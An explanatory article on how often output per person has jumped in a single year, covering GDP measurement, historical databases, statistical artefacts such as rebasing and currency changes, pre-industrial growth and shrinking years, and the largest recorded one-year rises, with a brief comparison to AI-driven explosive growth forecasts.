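# Ten-fold growth years: how often output per person has jumped, before and after industrialisation, and what that says about claims of sudden growth

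## What ten-fold growth means and how output per person is measured

Output per person, or GDP per capita, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Economists use it to compare living standards between countries and across centuries. It usually rises or falls by a few percent a year. A ten-fold growth year is one in which output per person reaches at least ten times the previous year's level, a rise of 900 percent or more.

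No year of ten-fold growth in output per person appears to have been recorded, either before industrialisation or since. This finding is based on the largest rises in the published series, not on an official tally. The largest one-year rise found so far is Equatorial Guinea's, from 990 dollars per person in 1996 to 2,380 in 1997, a factor of 2.4. These are inflation-adjusted World Bank figures, republished by the St. Louis Federal Reserve in the FRED series *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*. Ten-fold growth would have required about 9,900 dollars in 1997, a level the country did not reach until 2005. The finding also depends on coverage, because there are no annual figures for most of history and most of the world.

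### Three meanings of "ten-fold"

Writers use "ten-fold growth" and similar phrases to mean different things. If a country produces 100 units per person this year, multiplying its output by ten would bring it to 1,000 next year, growing at ten times a usual rate of 3 percent would bring it to 130, and growing by ten percent would bring it to 110.

The AI literature calls growth of world output above 30 percent a year "explosive growth", which readers easily mistake for output multiplying by ten. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, into a year-by-year path in which world output grows at its historical 2.07 percent until the end of 2026, by 15 percent in 2027 and by 30 percent a year from 2028. Output then passes ten times its 2026 level in 2036. That would be extraordinarily fast, but no single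 year comes close to ten-fold growth. Aschenbrenner also allows for "multiple doublings a year", a much stronger claim, since about three and a third doublings within twelve months make a ten-fold year.

Output can also multiply by ten without growth ever becoming explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a world in which AI can never contribute more than nine times the existing input to any task it automates. Full automation then raises world output ten-fold at most, and the rise may take so long that growth is not explosive in any year. A ten-fold rise over a century is growth of 2.3 percent a year, which few people would find unusual.

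Growth of ten percent a year is a topic in a different literature, on development. Werker (2012) looked for countries whose economies grew by at least 10 percent a year on average over any eight consecutive years, and listed Angola, Armenia and Azerbaijan among them. Eight years of such growth raise output by at least 114 percent, a little more than a doubling. Werker measured total output rather than output per person. If the population grows by 3 percent a year, output growth of 10 percent is only 6.8 percent per person.

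According to the University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project new 2023 update illuminates origins of modern economic growth*, average world output per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020. That means it multiplied by 13.7, not 12.7, because a rise of 100 percent is a doubling. The average growth rate was 1.3 percent a year, at which output per person takes about 176 years to multiply by ten.

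### How long a ten-fold rise takes

Output that grows at a steady rate *g* for *n* years multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*n*. Setting this equal to ten and taking logarithms gives the number of years:

*n* = ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln 10 is about 2.303.

| Growth per year | Years to multiply by ten |
|---|---|
| 2% | 116 |
| 7% | 34 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 30% | 8.8 |
| 47% | 6 |
| 100% | 3.3 |
| 900% | 1 |

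At low growth rates, dividing 230 by the percentage rate gives the approximate number of years output per person takes to multiply by ten. At 2 percent this gives 115 years, which is nearly right, but at 100 percent it gives 2.3 years, which is a year too short. Rearranging the formula gives the average growth needed for a ten-fold window, a run of years over which output per person multiplies by ten. A window of *n* years needs annual growth of 10^(1/*n*) − 1, or about 26 percent for a ten-year window.

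The average growth rate has to be the geometric one, which the UN Statistics Division (2026) also uses for growth over several years. If output doubles and then halves, the ordinary average of +100 and −50 percent is +25 percent a year, but the geometric average is zero, which is correct because output is back where it started. The difference matters a good deal for economies whose output rose and fell sharply, as it did in many pre-industrial ones.

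### Current prices, constant prices and purchasing power

Statisticians first record each year's output at that year's prices. These "nominal", or current-price, figures are no use for finding growth episodes, because they rise whenever prices do. If every price in a country rises ten-fold and production stays the same, nominal output also rises ten-fold. "Real", or constant-price, figures remove this effect by valuing every year's production at the prices of one base year.

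Converting to US dollars does not solve the problem. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Equatorial Guinea*, a series in current dollars, fell 29 percent between 1993 and 1994, while the constant-price series rose 12 percent. The CFA franc, which the country uses, lost half its value against the French franc in January 1994, so each CFA franc of output was worth fewer dollars.

A dollar also buys more in some countries than in others. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates adjust for this by giving the amount of local currency that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. The International Comparison Program calculates them from the prices of thousands of goods and services, in rounds several years apart. Output converted at these rates is measured in "international dollars", a hypothetical currency. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that an international dollar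 is meant to buy the same quantity and quality of goods everywhere and in every year.

PPP matters greatly for judging whether Poland is richer than Portugal, but much less for measuring growth. A single fixed conversion rate multiplies every year of a country's series by the same number, so the percentage changes stay the same. The safest growth rates therefore come from constant prices in the national currency, which the UN Statistics Division uses to calculate its own rates.

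### The main databases

The standard source for the distant past is the Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. The current release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries up to 2022. Maddison's original had 158 observations for the years before 1820, and the 2023 release has close to 2,800 pre-industrial data points. Earlier releases gave one estimate per half-century for that period, but the new one includes every available annual estimate. This matters here because we can't tell from two figures fifty years apart what happened in any one year.

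Our World in Data reproduces the compilers' warning that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900, or before 1950 in sub-Saharan Africa. Tax records allow something like a direct estimate in a few places (England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514). Much of the rest comes from an "indirect method", which infers output from real wages, the demand for food and the share of people living in towns. This method would miss a sudden surge in output that did not affect any of the three. It is hard to imagine a ten-fold surge like that, but easier to imagine a brief doubling in some mining district.

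Historians also have to choose which year's price comparison to base their estimates on. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, kept Maddison's 1990 comparison and added one from 2011. Where the two comparisons implied a different growth rate from the one a country had recorded, they spread the difference evenly over 1990 to 2011. Maddison growth rates for those two decades therefore differ from the national accounts by a fixed amount for each country, which cannot hide or create a spike in a single year.

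From 1950, economists usually use the Penn World Table. *Penn World Table version 11.0* (Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer, 2025) covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023, or at most 13,690 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The table holds several versions of real GDP. Its compilers recommend the version built on national-accounts growth rates for comparing growth, and other versions for comparing living standards or productive capacity. All of them measure total output, so users must divide by population to get output per person. The October 2025 release added the 2021 round of price comparisons. It also returned to China's official growth series (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published*, 2025). The Maddison Project still uses the economist Harry Wu's estimates, which are generally lower, so the two databases give different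 growth rates for China.

The World Bank's series is the most convenient for finding extremes, because it already comes as yearly percentage changes and includes many very small states. Our World in Data's *Annual growth of GDP per capita* presents it for 1961 to 2024, calculated from constant 2015 dollars, and the underlying database covers more than 200 countries and territories. The Bank added figures for 2025 on July 1, 2026, according to its *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026). FRED labels its copy of the Equatorial Guinea series "2010 U.S. Dollars", but the constant-price and current-price figures are equal in 2015, so the base year is actually 2015.

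A newer project, the Global Macro Database, merges these sources with dozens of national histories. Its *Technical Appendix* (Müller, Xu and Lehbib, 2026) lists real GDP for 227 countries, starting as early as 1270. For recent decades, all four databases draw heavily on the same national accounts, so if none of them shows a ten-fold year, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### How a jump can appear on paper

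Switching between exchange rates can create the appearance of growth. The World Bank's *Accounting for Parallel Exchange Rates* (2022) reports that in 2021 a dollar cost 1,507 Lebanese pounds at the official rate and 16,212 on the street. Lebanon's output in dollars therefore looks nearly eleven times larger at the official rate than at the street rate. An analyst who used the street rate for one year and the official rate for the next would record ten-fold growth even if output had not changed.

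The Bank's staff chose 11,755 pounds, a composite of the rates at which people actually traded. They do this whenever they judge an official rate unrepresentative, as the World Bank's *What is the DEC conversion factor?* explains. Other institutions choose differently. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Comparability of Africa's GDP Statistics among National and International Outlets* (2026) compares the dollar figures that international bodies publish for 54 countries. It reports the widest gap for South Sudan in 2017, when the International Monetary Fund's and the UN's figures differed by a factor of two.

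Changes of currency can cause far larger errors. Turkey removed six zeros from the lira in 2005, so a compiler has to divide every earlier figure by a million. If the compiler forgets, output seems to collapse, and if someone had already converted the figures, dividing them again makes output seem to rise a million-fold. Brazil went through four changes at 1,000 to one and a last one at 2,750 to one between 1967 and 1994. Missing just one of these conversions can create a spurious factor of a thousand, though errors this large are at least easy to spot.

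A new base year can create a false jump that is harder to spot because it looks plausible. When statisticians "rebase" GDP, they update the reference prices and usually add activities that the old method missed. In 2014 Nigeria moved its base year from 1990 to 2010, and its GDP went from 270 to 510 billion dollars. ODI, a London think tank, puts the upward shift at 59.5 percent for 2010 and 89.2 percent for 2013. The statisticians at first revised only the years from 2010 on, so joining the old figure for 2009 to the new one for 2010 added a leap of about 60 percent to any real growth. *A Note on GDP Rebasing / Re-benchmarking Exercise* (2014), from Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, warned that comparing growth rates across the change was "likely to be misleading". The bureau has since rebased again, and Africa Check's *Nigeria rebases its economy again* (2025) reports that this raised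 measured output for 2024 by 34.4 percent, with no change in actual output.

Nigeria's first revision was unusually large. UNECA (2018) listed the effect of rebasing in fifteen other countries, which ranged from a cut of 11.6 percent in Paraguay to a rise of 70 percent in Nicaragua. A new base year can therefore make output appear to nearly double when it has not. This can seriously distort a ranking of the fastest years on record, but it is far smaller than a ten-fold rise.

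Border changes can distort the figures in a similar way. The Maddison series for Britain covers only England before 1700, and the series for the Netherlands covers only the province of Holland before 1807. Without a correction, output per person would jump in those years because the figures begin to include other people. Bolt and van Zanden flag both switches and adjust for them. Since new territory adds people as well as production, the false jump can be no larger than the ratio between output per person in the part and output per person in the whole.

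Compilers look for jumps caused by errors, and in doing so they may remove real ones. Müller and colleagues inspect more than 4,000 charts by eye and check each implausible change against other sources and known economic shocks. If they judge a figure to be an error, they replace it from a better source, or leave the year blank if there is none. Where two sources don't overlap, they bridge the gap with the median growth rate of the surrounding years, so that year cannot show a spike. A real ten-fold year in a well-documented country would pass these checks, but one in a country with a single weak source and no known oil strike or war to explain it might well be left blank.

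## How often economies grew and shrank before and after industrialisation

Historians have reconstructed yearly output per person for a few European countries, some as far back as the thirteenth century. Until about 1800, output fell almost as often as it rose. Falls then became rarer, and after 1950 they also became much smaller, but growth in the years when output rose hardly sped up. A ten-fold year was probably out of reach before industrialisation, because most of the richest societies had only four or five times the income people need for bare survival.

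### How historians estimate output before official statistics

Historians estimate past output per person from records kept for other purposes, such as tax receipts, wage payments and manor accounts. *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) brings together these estimates for six economies: England (Great Britain from 1700), Holland, central and northern Italy, Spain, Sweden and Portugal.

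England has the best records of what people produced. For farming, historians use the accounts of medieval manors, then inventories of dead farmers' property, and from 1720 the account books of working farms. They multiply the acreage of each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by what each animal produced. For industry, they use wool exports, the number of blast furnaces at work, the duties on tin and the number of book titles. Services are harder to measure. The exchequer recorded government revenue every year, but nobody recorded the output of servants or landlords, so historians assume that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as the population.

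Italy has no comparable farm records before the mid-nineteenth century, so the historian Paolo Malanima used the indirect method. He assumed that a 10 percent rise in income raises food consumption by 4 percent and a 10 percent rise in food prices cuts it by 5 percent. For the rest of the economy, he relied mainly on how town populations and non-farm output were related in 1861–1936. The series for Spain, Portugal and early Holland use similar methods.

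An estimate of this kind could hardly show a ten-fold year even if one had happened. Under Malanima's assumption, a ten-fold rise in incomes would raise food consumption only 2.5-fold (10^0.4). The rest would have to show up in town populations, which change over decades. The English method doesn't have this limit, because ten times as much grain in the manor accounts would mean ten times as much in the estimate.

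Some historians estimate national income from wages instead, but they know a labourer's daily wage much better than the number of days he worked. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270–1870*, think that English workers in the fifteenth century used their higher incomes to work fewer days a year. If so, multiplying their daily wage by a fixed number of days would overstate what they earned and produced.

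Even the English figures are much less reliable for single years than for long trends. Between about 1550 and 1720, each farm appears in the records only once, when the farmer died, and historians often have fewer than ten observations of crop yields for a given year. If the farmers who died in 1610 happened to have better land than those who died in 1611, the country seems to have had a bad harvest in 1611. For the century before 1550 there are few farm records, so Broadberry and colleagues filled the gap with an estimate based on demand, which makes output look too smooth.

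They compared the resulting swings in GDP with those in farm prices, which come from more consistent records. The figures below are average deviations, in percent.

| Period | Main farm records | GDP, first estimate | GDP, rescaled | Farm prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1271–1450 | Manor accounts | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 1451–1550 | Few (estimated from demand) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 1551–1720 | Inventories of dead farmers | 5.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
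| 1721–1870 | Farm account books | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

Farm prices were about equally unstable in the first three periods, yet the first estimate of GDP makes the economy look more than twice as unstable in 1551–1720 as in the century before. Most of that difference must come from the records. Broadberry and colleagues therefore rescaled the swings in GDP so that their ratio to price swings was the same in every period. They did not change the long-run trend or the dates of booms and slumps. This adjustment may make the medieval swings too small. Farming made up 45.5 percent of English output in 1381 and 26.7 percent in 1700, so a bad harvest of a given size should have hurt the economy more in the Middle Ages than it did later.

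With or without the rescaling, the swings are tiny compared with a ten-fold rise. In one of the sharpest recessions on record, after Edward III went to war with France and an embargo stopped wool exports, output fell from 5.1 percent above trend in 1338 to 7.8 percent below it in 1339, a drop of 13 percentage points. Without the rescaling, the drop would be about 20 points.

### Growing years and shrinking years

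Most research on long-run growth asks why some economies grow faster than others. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, asked how much of the difference comes from the years in which economies shrink. They split the average growth of output per person, *g*, into two parts:

*g* = *f*₊*g*₊ + *f*₋*g*₋

Here *f*₊ is the share of years in which output per person grew, and *g*₊, the growing rate, is the average growth in those years. *f*₋ is the share of years in which output per person shrank, and *g*₋, the shrinking rate, is the average growth in those years, which is negative. Since the two shares add up to one, only three of the four numbers can vary independently.

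Suppose a country grows by 3 percent in two years out of three and shrinks by 3 percent in the third. Its average growth is 1 percent a year. It can double that average by growing at 4.5 percent in its good years, or by keeping the same rates and shrinking in only one year out of six. In the second case it gets richer just as quickly, even though it never grows by more than 3 percent in a year.

Broadberry and Wallis applied this method to three datasets. The most recent is an earlier edition of the Penn World Table, covering 142 countries from 1950 to 2011. They sorted the countries into five groups by income per person in 2000, measured in 2005 dollars. The table in this section compares the richest and poorest groups. Dividing each contribution by its share of years gives the growing and shrinking rates.

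| 1950–2011 | Over $20,000 | Under $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years growing | 84% | 63% |
| Growing rate | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Shrinking rate | −2.3% | −4.4% |
| Contribution of growing years | 3.19 points | 2.48 points |
| Contribution of shrinking years | −0.37 points | −1.63 points |
| Average growth | 2.83% | 0.85% |

In growing years, the poorest countries grew slightly faster than the richest did. They fell behind because they had more than twice as many shrinking years, and because they shrank nearly twice as fast in those years. Broadberry and Wallis calculate that shrinking years account for 64 percent of the gap in average growth and growing years for 36 percent.

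I would put the weight even more heavily on how often countries shrink.

If a poor country had grown in the same share of years as the richest group, but kept its own rates of growth and shrinkage, it would have grown by about 2.6 percent a year, closing almost nine-tenths of the gap. Broadberry and Wallis removed six oil producers, including Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, from the richest group, so the comparison omits some of the places where output is most likely to jump.

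The second dataset follows 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia from the nineteenth century to 2008. *Growing, Shrinking and Long Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2017) is an earlier version of the article. It gives the rates in full, and its averages agree with those in the later version.

| 18 countries | 1820–1870 | 1870–1910 | 1910–1950 | 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
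| Share of years growing | 66% | 67% | 65% | 88% |
| Growing rate | 3.88% | 3.16% | 5.20% | 3.06% |
| Shrinking rate | −3.04% | −2.30% | −6.10% | −1.23% |
| Average growth | 1.40% | 1.31% | 1.23% | 2.55% |

Growth in growing years was fastest in 1910–1950, but average growth across all years was slowest in that period. Two world wars and the Depression cut output, and much of the fast growth was a rebound that only restored what countries had lost. After 1950 average growth doubled, even though growth in growing years slowed. Comparing the first period with the last, Broadberry and Wallis attribute about four-fifths of the improvement in average growth to less shrinking and one-fifth to changes in growing years.

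Annual series for Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain cover the centuries before that, with the longest beginning in 1270. These economies shrank in roughly half of all years before 1800 and in about a third during the nineteenth century. Fast growth usually came with fast shrinking, although Britain was an exception. The most extreme case is the Netherlands in 1600–1650. In the 2017 version, Dutch output per person grew by an average of 11.9 percent in the years when it grew, a rate that would multiply it by ten in about 20 years. But it grew in only 46 percent of the years in that period and shrank by an average of 10.1 percent in the others, so its average growth over the half-century was 0.02 percent a year.

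These averages also allow a rough check for hidden ten-fold years. A ten-fold increase is a rise of 900 percent, so it would add 900 points to the total of a period's yearly rises. The largest total for any period is about 274 points, for the Dutch economy in 1600–1650 (23 good years at an average of 11.9 percent). If the rates are logarithmic, a ten-fold increase adds only 230 points, and two Dutch half-centuries between 1550 and 1650 have totals large enough to contain one. But that single year would have to account for more than four-fifths of its half-century's total, and nothing like it appears in the annual Dutch series that Fouquet and Broadberry plotted.

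Growth spells in this period were also short. Broadberry and colleagues find that in England between 1270 and 1500, expansions lasted 1.8 years on average and contractions 1.6 years. *European business cycles and economic growth, 1300-2000* (Broadberry and Lennard, 2024) covers nine economies and dates the modern pattern of long expansions and short recessions to the nineteenth century.

Fouquet and Broadberry counted how often their six economies grew by at least 1.5 percent in each of four consecutive years. Before 1800, such runs took up only 1 or 2 percent of the years in any century. The share rose to 5 percent in the nineteenth century and 40 percent in the twentieth. They also counted slumps, in which output per person fell by at least 1.5 percent in three consecutive years. These took up 8 to 9 percent of years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but only 2 to 3 percent in the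 nineteenth and twentieth. Sustained growth therefore became common because bad years interrupted it less often, and it did not require faster growth in individual years.

### Britain in the eighteenth century

Britain is the most interesting case because it industrialised first. If industrialisation began with a burst of unusually fast years, they should appear in the British figures after 1750. Broadberry and Wallis find the opposite:

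| Britain | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years growing | 52% | 54% |
| Growing rate | 2.85% | 2.47% |
| Shrinking rate | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| Contribution of growing years | 1.48 points | 1.34 points |
| Contribution of shrinking years | −1.33 points | −0.91 points |
| Average growth | 0.15% | 0.43% |

In the first half of the eighteenth century, Britain's economy grew in 52 percent of years, by an average of 2.85 percent, which added 1.48 percentage points to average annual growth. It shrank in the other 48 percent, by an average of 2.78 percent, which subtracted 1.33 points. Average growth was therefore 0.15 percent a year. After 1750, years of growth were slightly more common but growth in them was slower, so they added 0.14 points less than before. Years of shrinkage subtracted 0.42 points less. Average growth rose by 0.28 points, all of it because Britain's economy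 shrank less.

The pattern did not last. The 2017 version, whose growing and shrinking rates for 1750–1800 match the later ones, puts average growth at 0.79 percent for 1800–1870. Good years then added 1.85 points, up from 1.34, while bad years subtracted 1.05 points, slightly more than before. In these data, milder bad years explain the start of British industrial growth, but the second acceleration came entirely from the larger contribution of good years.

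The figures for 1700–1750 have changed a great deal between versions. In 2017 Broadberry and Wallis put the growing rate at 4.76 percent and the shrinking rate at −4.31 percent, with average growth of 0.23 percent. The change most likely comes from rescaling the British series, which cuts the measured swings before 1720 by more than half. The growing rate fell by 2.3 percentage points between the two halves of the eighteenth century in the old figures, but falls by only 0.4 points in the new ones. Most of the fall in the old figures was therefore probably noise from farmers' probate inventories.

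The conclusion about shrinking held after the revision, but the estimated growing rate is imprecise, since it can fall by 40 percent when historians treat their sources differently. This error is less worrying in a search for extreme years, because thin records made growth in good years look faster than it was. The old figures were therefore more likely to contain a false spike than to miss a real one.

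A second dispute concerns the years after 1750. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, doubts the farm output figures behind the British series, in which output per head rises by 5.5 percent between 1750 and 1800. Three other estimates show it falling by 25 to 35 percent. The series also implies that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person in the 1800s, more than the 81 pounds of beef and pork that the average person in China ate in 2018. Evidence on heights also supports Goldstone's doubts, since English people born late in the eighteenth century were shorter as adults than those born a few decades earlier.

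Goldstone recalculated growth assuming that farm output per head fell by 25 percent. Using ten-year averages, this lowers the estimate of growth in output per person after 1750 from 0.39 to 0.20 percent a year, compared with 0.18 percent in the first half of the century. If he is right, growth hardly improved before 1800, so there is little improvement that less shrinking could explain. Several independent farm estimates and the evidence on heights together make his case strong. His case does not affect the finding for later periods, which rests on much better data.

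### Why economies began to shrink less

Broadberry and Wallis consider four immediate causes and find that none explains much. The most obvious is the decline of farming, since bad weather could cut farm output by 10 or 20 percent in a year. Farming's share of British output fell from over 45 percent in 1381 to 22 percent in 1841. But when they recalculate growth in 1800–1870 as though farming had kept its 1381 share, total output still grows by 1.74 percent a year, compared with the actual 2.07 percent. A smaller farm sector reduces the effect of both good and bad harvests on total output.

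Growth in good years slowed in most of these countries, which is evidence against new technology as the explanation for fewer years of shrinking. New technology could in principle turn a small fall into a small rise, but it should also speed up growth in good years. Productivity growth in Britain was also modest, rising from 0.05 percent a year in 1760–1780 to 0.35 percent in 1831–1873. Slower population growth cannot explain the British case either, because births rose and deaths fell after 1750. Studies of British budgets after 1945 found that government efforts to smooth the business cycle tended to make the swings worse.

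Broadberry and Wallis conclude that political stability is the deeper cause. Between 1875 and 2015, only 2 percent of governments in their 18 rich countries came to power irregularly, for example through a coup or civil war, compared with 23 percent in the rest of the world. The explanation is plausible because a coup can disrupt contracts, trade and investment all at once, but their own data partly conflict with it. Political upheaval becomes rarer as income rises from the third of their eight income groups to the seventh, but years in which economies shrank become hardly any rarer. Economic collapse can also bring governments down, so the causation may partly run the other way.

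### Population growth and the Black Death

Periods of growth before industrialisation raised income per person little in the long run, partly because the population grew too. The English economist Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in 1798. When incomes rise, people marry earlier and have more children, and fewer of them die young. The population grows but the amount of land doesn't, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. A new crop or a better plough therefore increases a country's population but eventually leaves people no richer than before.

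Malthusian pressure takes decades to work, so it can stop slow growth from accumulating but cannot prevent a sudden jump, because no population can grow ten-fold in a year to match. It therefore helps to explain why pre-industrial incomes stayed low, but not why they never jumped.

The mechanism also works in reverse. If many people die and the land and tools remain, the survivors have more to work with. This happened in much of Europe after the Black Death arrived in the late 1340s. Fouquet and Broadberry find that output per person in Italy rose by 40 percent between 1350 and 1420. When the population began to grow again in the fifteenth century, incomes fell back, as Malthus would have predicted.

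According to the figures Goldstone uses, output per person in England grew by 0.57 percent a year in the second half of the fourteenth century, or by about a third in total. Total output fell at the same time because there were far fewer workers. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that total output was 11 percent above trend in 1348 and 7.6 percent below it in 1351, when the worst recession in their six centuries of data began. Nuvolari and Ricci, whom Goldstone also cites, estimate that English incomes only recovered to their mid-thirteenth-century level.

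A plague's death toll also limits how much it can raise output per person. If a share *d* of the population dies and total output stays the same, output per person multiplies by 1/(1 − *d*), so the death of half the population would at most double it. For a ten-fold rise, nine in ten people would have to die, and the survivors would have to produce as much as the whole population did before.

Not every country followed Malthus's pattern. Spain also lost much of its population, but its incomes did not rise even temporarily. Broadberry and Wallis follow the Spanish historians Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura, who point out that Spain already had plenty of land and few people. The deaths there broke up trading networks and left the survivors more isolated. In England and Holland, the population returned to its old level in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but English incomes held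 steady instead of falling, and Dutch incomes rose.

### Short bursts followed by stagnation

Goldstone calls the growth spells of pre-industrial societies "efflorescences". A cluster of improvements in farming, transport or trade raises incomes for a few decades. Once the improvements have spread through the economy, growth stops, and incomes may stay at the new level for a century or more.

Holland is his clearest example. Better ships, windmills, drainage and fishing, along with control of the Baltic trade, raised output per person by 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s. The population grew by 37 percent over the same period, so the gain did not come simply from fewer people sharing the land. By the 1670s output per person had fallen 18.5 percent below its peak, and in 1800–1807 it was still only 4.4 percent above that peak.

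England had two bursts of growth in output per person before 1750. The first followed the Black Death. The second came in 1650–1700, when exports of lighter woollen cloth boomed, the population fell slightly, and output per person grew by 0.79 percent a year. Outside these two half-centuries, Goldstone finds essentially no growth between the 1270s and the 1750s. He also calculates that normal population growth would have wiped out the gains of 1650–1700. He seems to overstate the effect, because he holds total output fixed, and the additional people would have produced something too.

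Other countries had bursts of similar size. Fouquet and Broadberry estimate that Swedish output per person rose by 41 percent in the first half of the seventeenth century. It fell by almost 30 percent over three decades after Sweden lost its great-power status in the early eighteenth century. Portugal's output per person fell by about 40 percent in the first half of the sixteenth century, a period of poor weather, then partly recovered. Output per person was therefore not flat before industrialisation, even though the gains came to little in the very long run.

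Historians disagree about whether these bursts belong to a single process that led to the Industrial Revolution. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (2025) traces north-west Europe's upward trend back to the fourteenth century and contrasts it with China's Yangzi Delta, where the economy alternately grew and shrank and incomes eventually fell to a new low. On this view, England and Holland stood out because they kept their gains. Goldstone replies that keeping them was not unusual. Output per person in central and northern Italy was the same in 1750 as in 1500, about 40 percent above the English level of 1400–1650, and no industrial revolution followed. The two sides mostly disagree about how to interpret the early bursts, and neither has found one that even doubled output per person within a few decades.

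### Whether a ten-fold rise was possible

Average incomes in the pre-industrial world varied too little for a ten-fold rise, at least for whole countries. Goldstone compares the highest average incomes reached in several societies, including Roman Italy under Augustus, Renaissance Italy, Song China and eighteenth-century Britain. Most of these peaks lie within about 15 percent of one another, and he concludes that incomes had a ceiling of roughly $1,800 a year in 1990 international dollars. Economic historians usually put bare subsistence at about $400 a year in the same units, a little over a dollar a day.

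The highest income in the pre-industrial world, about 1,800 dollars per person, was 4.5 times the 400 dollars of a country on the edge of starvation. Even a country that rose from the lowest level to the highest in a single year would have achieved less than half of a ten-fold rise, which would have required reaching 4,000 dollars.

Goldstone's ceiling leaves out Holland because he considers its population of under a million too small to compare with whole countries. That is reasonable for his purposes, but a small, rich province is where one would look for an extreme. Fouquet and Broadberry include Holland, and the scale on their chart of output per person up to 1800 ends at 3,000 dollars. That upper limit is only 7.5 times subsistence, and Holland's rise took centuries.

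The range within any one country was narrower still. According to Broadberry and colleagues, British output per person grew about five-fold between the mid-fourteenth century, when it was near its lowest, and the mid-nineteenth. That is half of a ten-fold rise, over five centuries that included both the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution. In 1930, without these data, John Maynard Keynes guessed that the best periods before 1700 were "at the utmost 100 per cent better" than others. His guess was roughly right for England and Italy.

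These ratios are rough because converting medieval grain and cloth into 1990 dollars involves a lot of guesswork. A famine could also push output below subsistence for a year or two while people ate their stores, and a silver town or trading port may have passed 1,800 dollars without noticeably changing the national average. Still, for output per person to have grown ten-fold in a year, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the entire rise from the lowest level to the highest would have to happen within twelve months.

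Economies have had far more room to grow since industrialisation. In Broadberry and Wallis's modern data, every country in the richest group had at least ten times the income per person of every country in the poorest. A poor country could now multiply its output per person by ten without exceeding the level that the richest countries have already reached.

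## The largest rises in a single year

No country's output per person has come close to rising ten-fold in a single year. The largest rise found so far is Equatorial Guinea's in 1997, by a factor of 2.4. In every other case, output per person less than doubled. Almost all the countries with very large rises either were recovering from a sudden collapse or had recently begun to pump oil.

### The record years

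The table lists the largest rises found, all of 46 percent or more. All but one of the figures are changes in real output per person, calculated from the World Bank's *GDP per capita (constant 2015 US$)*. FRED republishes this series by country as *Constant GDP per capita*, and the table uses FRED's copies for Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Liberia, Oman, Macao, Rwanda, Iraq, Kuwait, Bosnia and Lebanon. These are places with a known war, oil strike or other upheaval, so a search of the whole database might add a few more.

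| Country | Year | Rise | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 1997 | 140% | New oil |
| Libya | 2012 | 92% | Oil exports resumed after civil war |
| Liberia | 1997 | 91% | End of civil war |
| Oman | 1968 | 77% | New oil |
| Macao | 2023 | 75% | Tourists returned after the pandemic |
| Oman | 1967 | 62% | New oil |
| Rwanda | 1995 | 62% | Recovery after the genocide |
| Guyana | 2022 | over 60% (total output only) | New oil |
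| Equatorial Guinea | 1996 | 60% | New oil |
| Iraq | 1990 | 56% | Unclear |
| Equatorial Guinea | 2001 | 53% | New oil |
| Kuwait | 1992 | 51% | Recovery after the Gulf War |
| Iraq | 2004 | 49% | Recovery after the 2003 invasion |
| Bosnia | 1996 | 48% | End of civil war |
| Lebanon | 1991 | 46% | End of civil war |

The World Bank's figures start in 1960, so they exclude the recoveries after the Second World War. In the Maddison estimates, output per person in 1946 rose by roughly half in France and two-thirds in the Netherlands, as both countries regained what they had lost under occupation.

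An older version of the World Bank series, which IndexMundi's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* reproduces, shows Bosnia's output per person rising 92 percent, from 769 dollars in 1995 to 1,478 in 1996. A few years ago, that rise would have put Bosnia level with Libya. Statisticians have since raised the 1995 figure by about 30 percent relative to the later years, which cuts the rise to 48 percent. The Penn World Table, in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Bosnia and Herzegovina*, puts growth in total output at 54 percent.

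The newer version may not be better. It shows output per person growing by 16 percent in both 1994 and 1995, when Bosnia was at war and Sarajevo was under siege. If output in those years was lower than these figures imply, the rebound was larger than 48 percent.

Iraq's rise in 1990 is even harder to believe. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and the United Nations responded with an embargo on Iraqi oil. Nothing obvious could have raised output per person by more than half that year, and the series then falls by 64 percent in 1991. The 1990 figure may be an error.

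### How common smaller jumps are

No published study appears to count how often a country's output per person has grown by more than 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent in a single year. The nearest thing, *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker 2012), counts longer episodes. It lists 33 episodes between 1960 and 2010 of double-digit growth in total output lasting eight years or more, with no country having more than one.

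Worldwide counts are available for a few years. StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of Equatorial Guinea* (2024) ranks the country's growth each year against that of every other country in the World Bank's data. In 2007 its output per person grew by 10.0 percent, which ranked 14th of 205, so only 14 countries grew that fast even though the world economy was booming. In 1998 it ranked second of 199 with 19.0 percent, so at most one country passed 20 percent that year, most likely Iraq at 31 percent.

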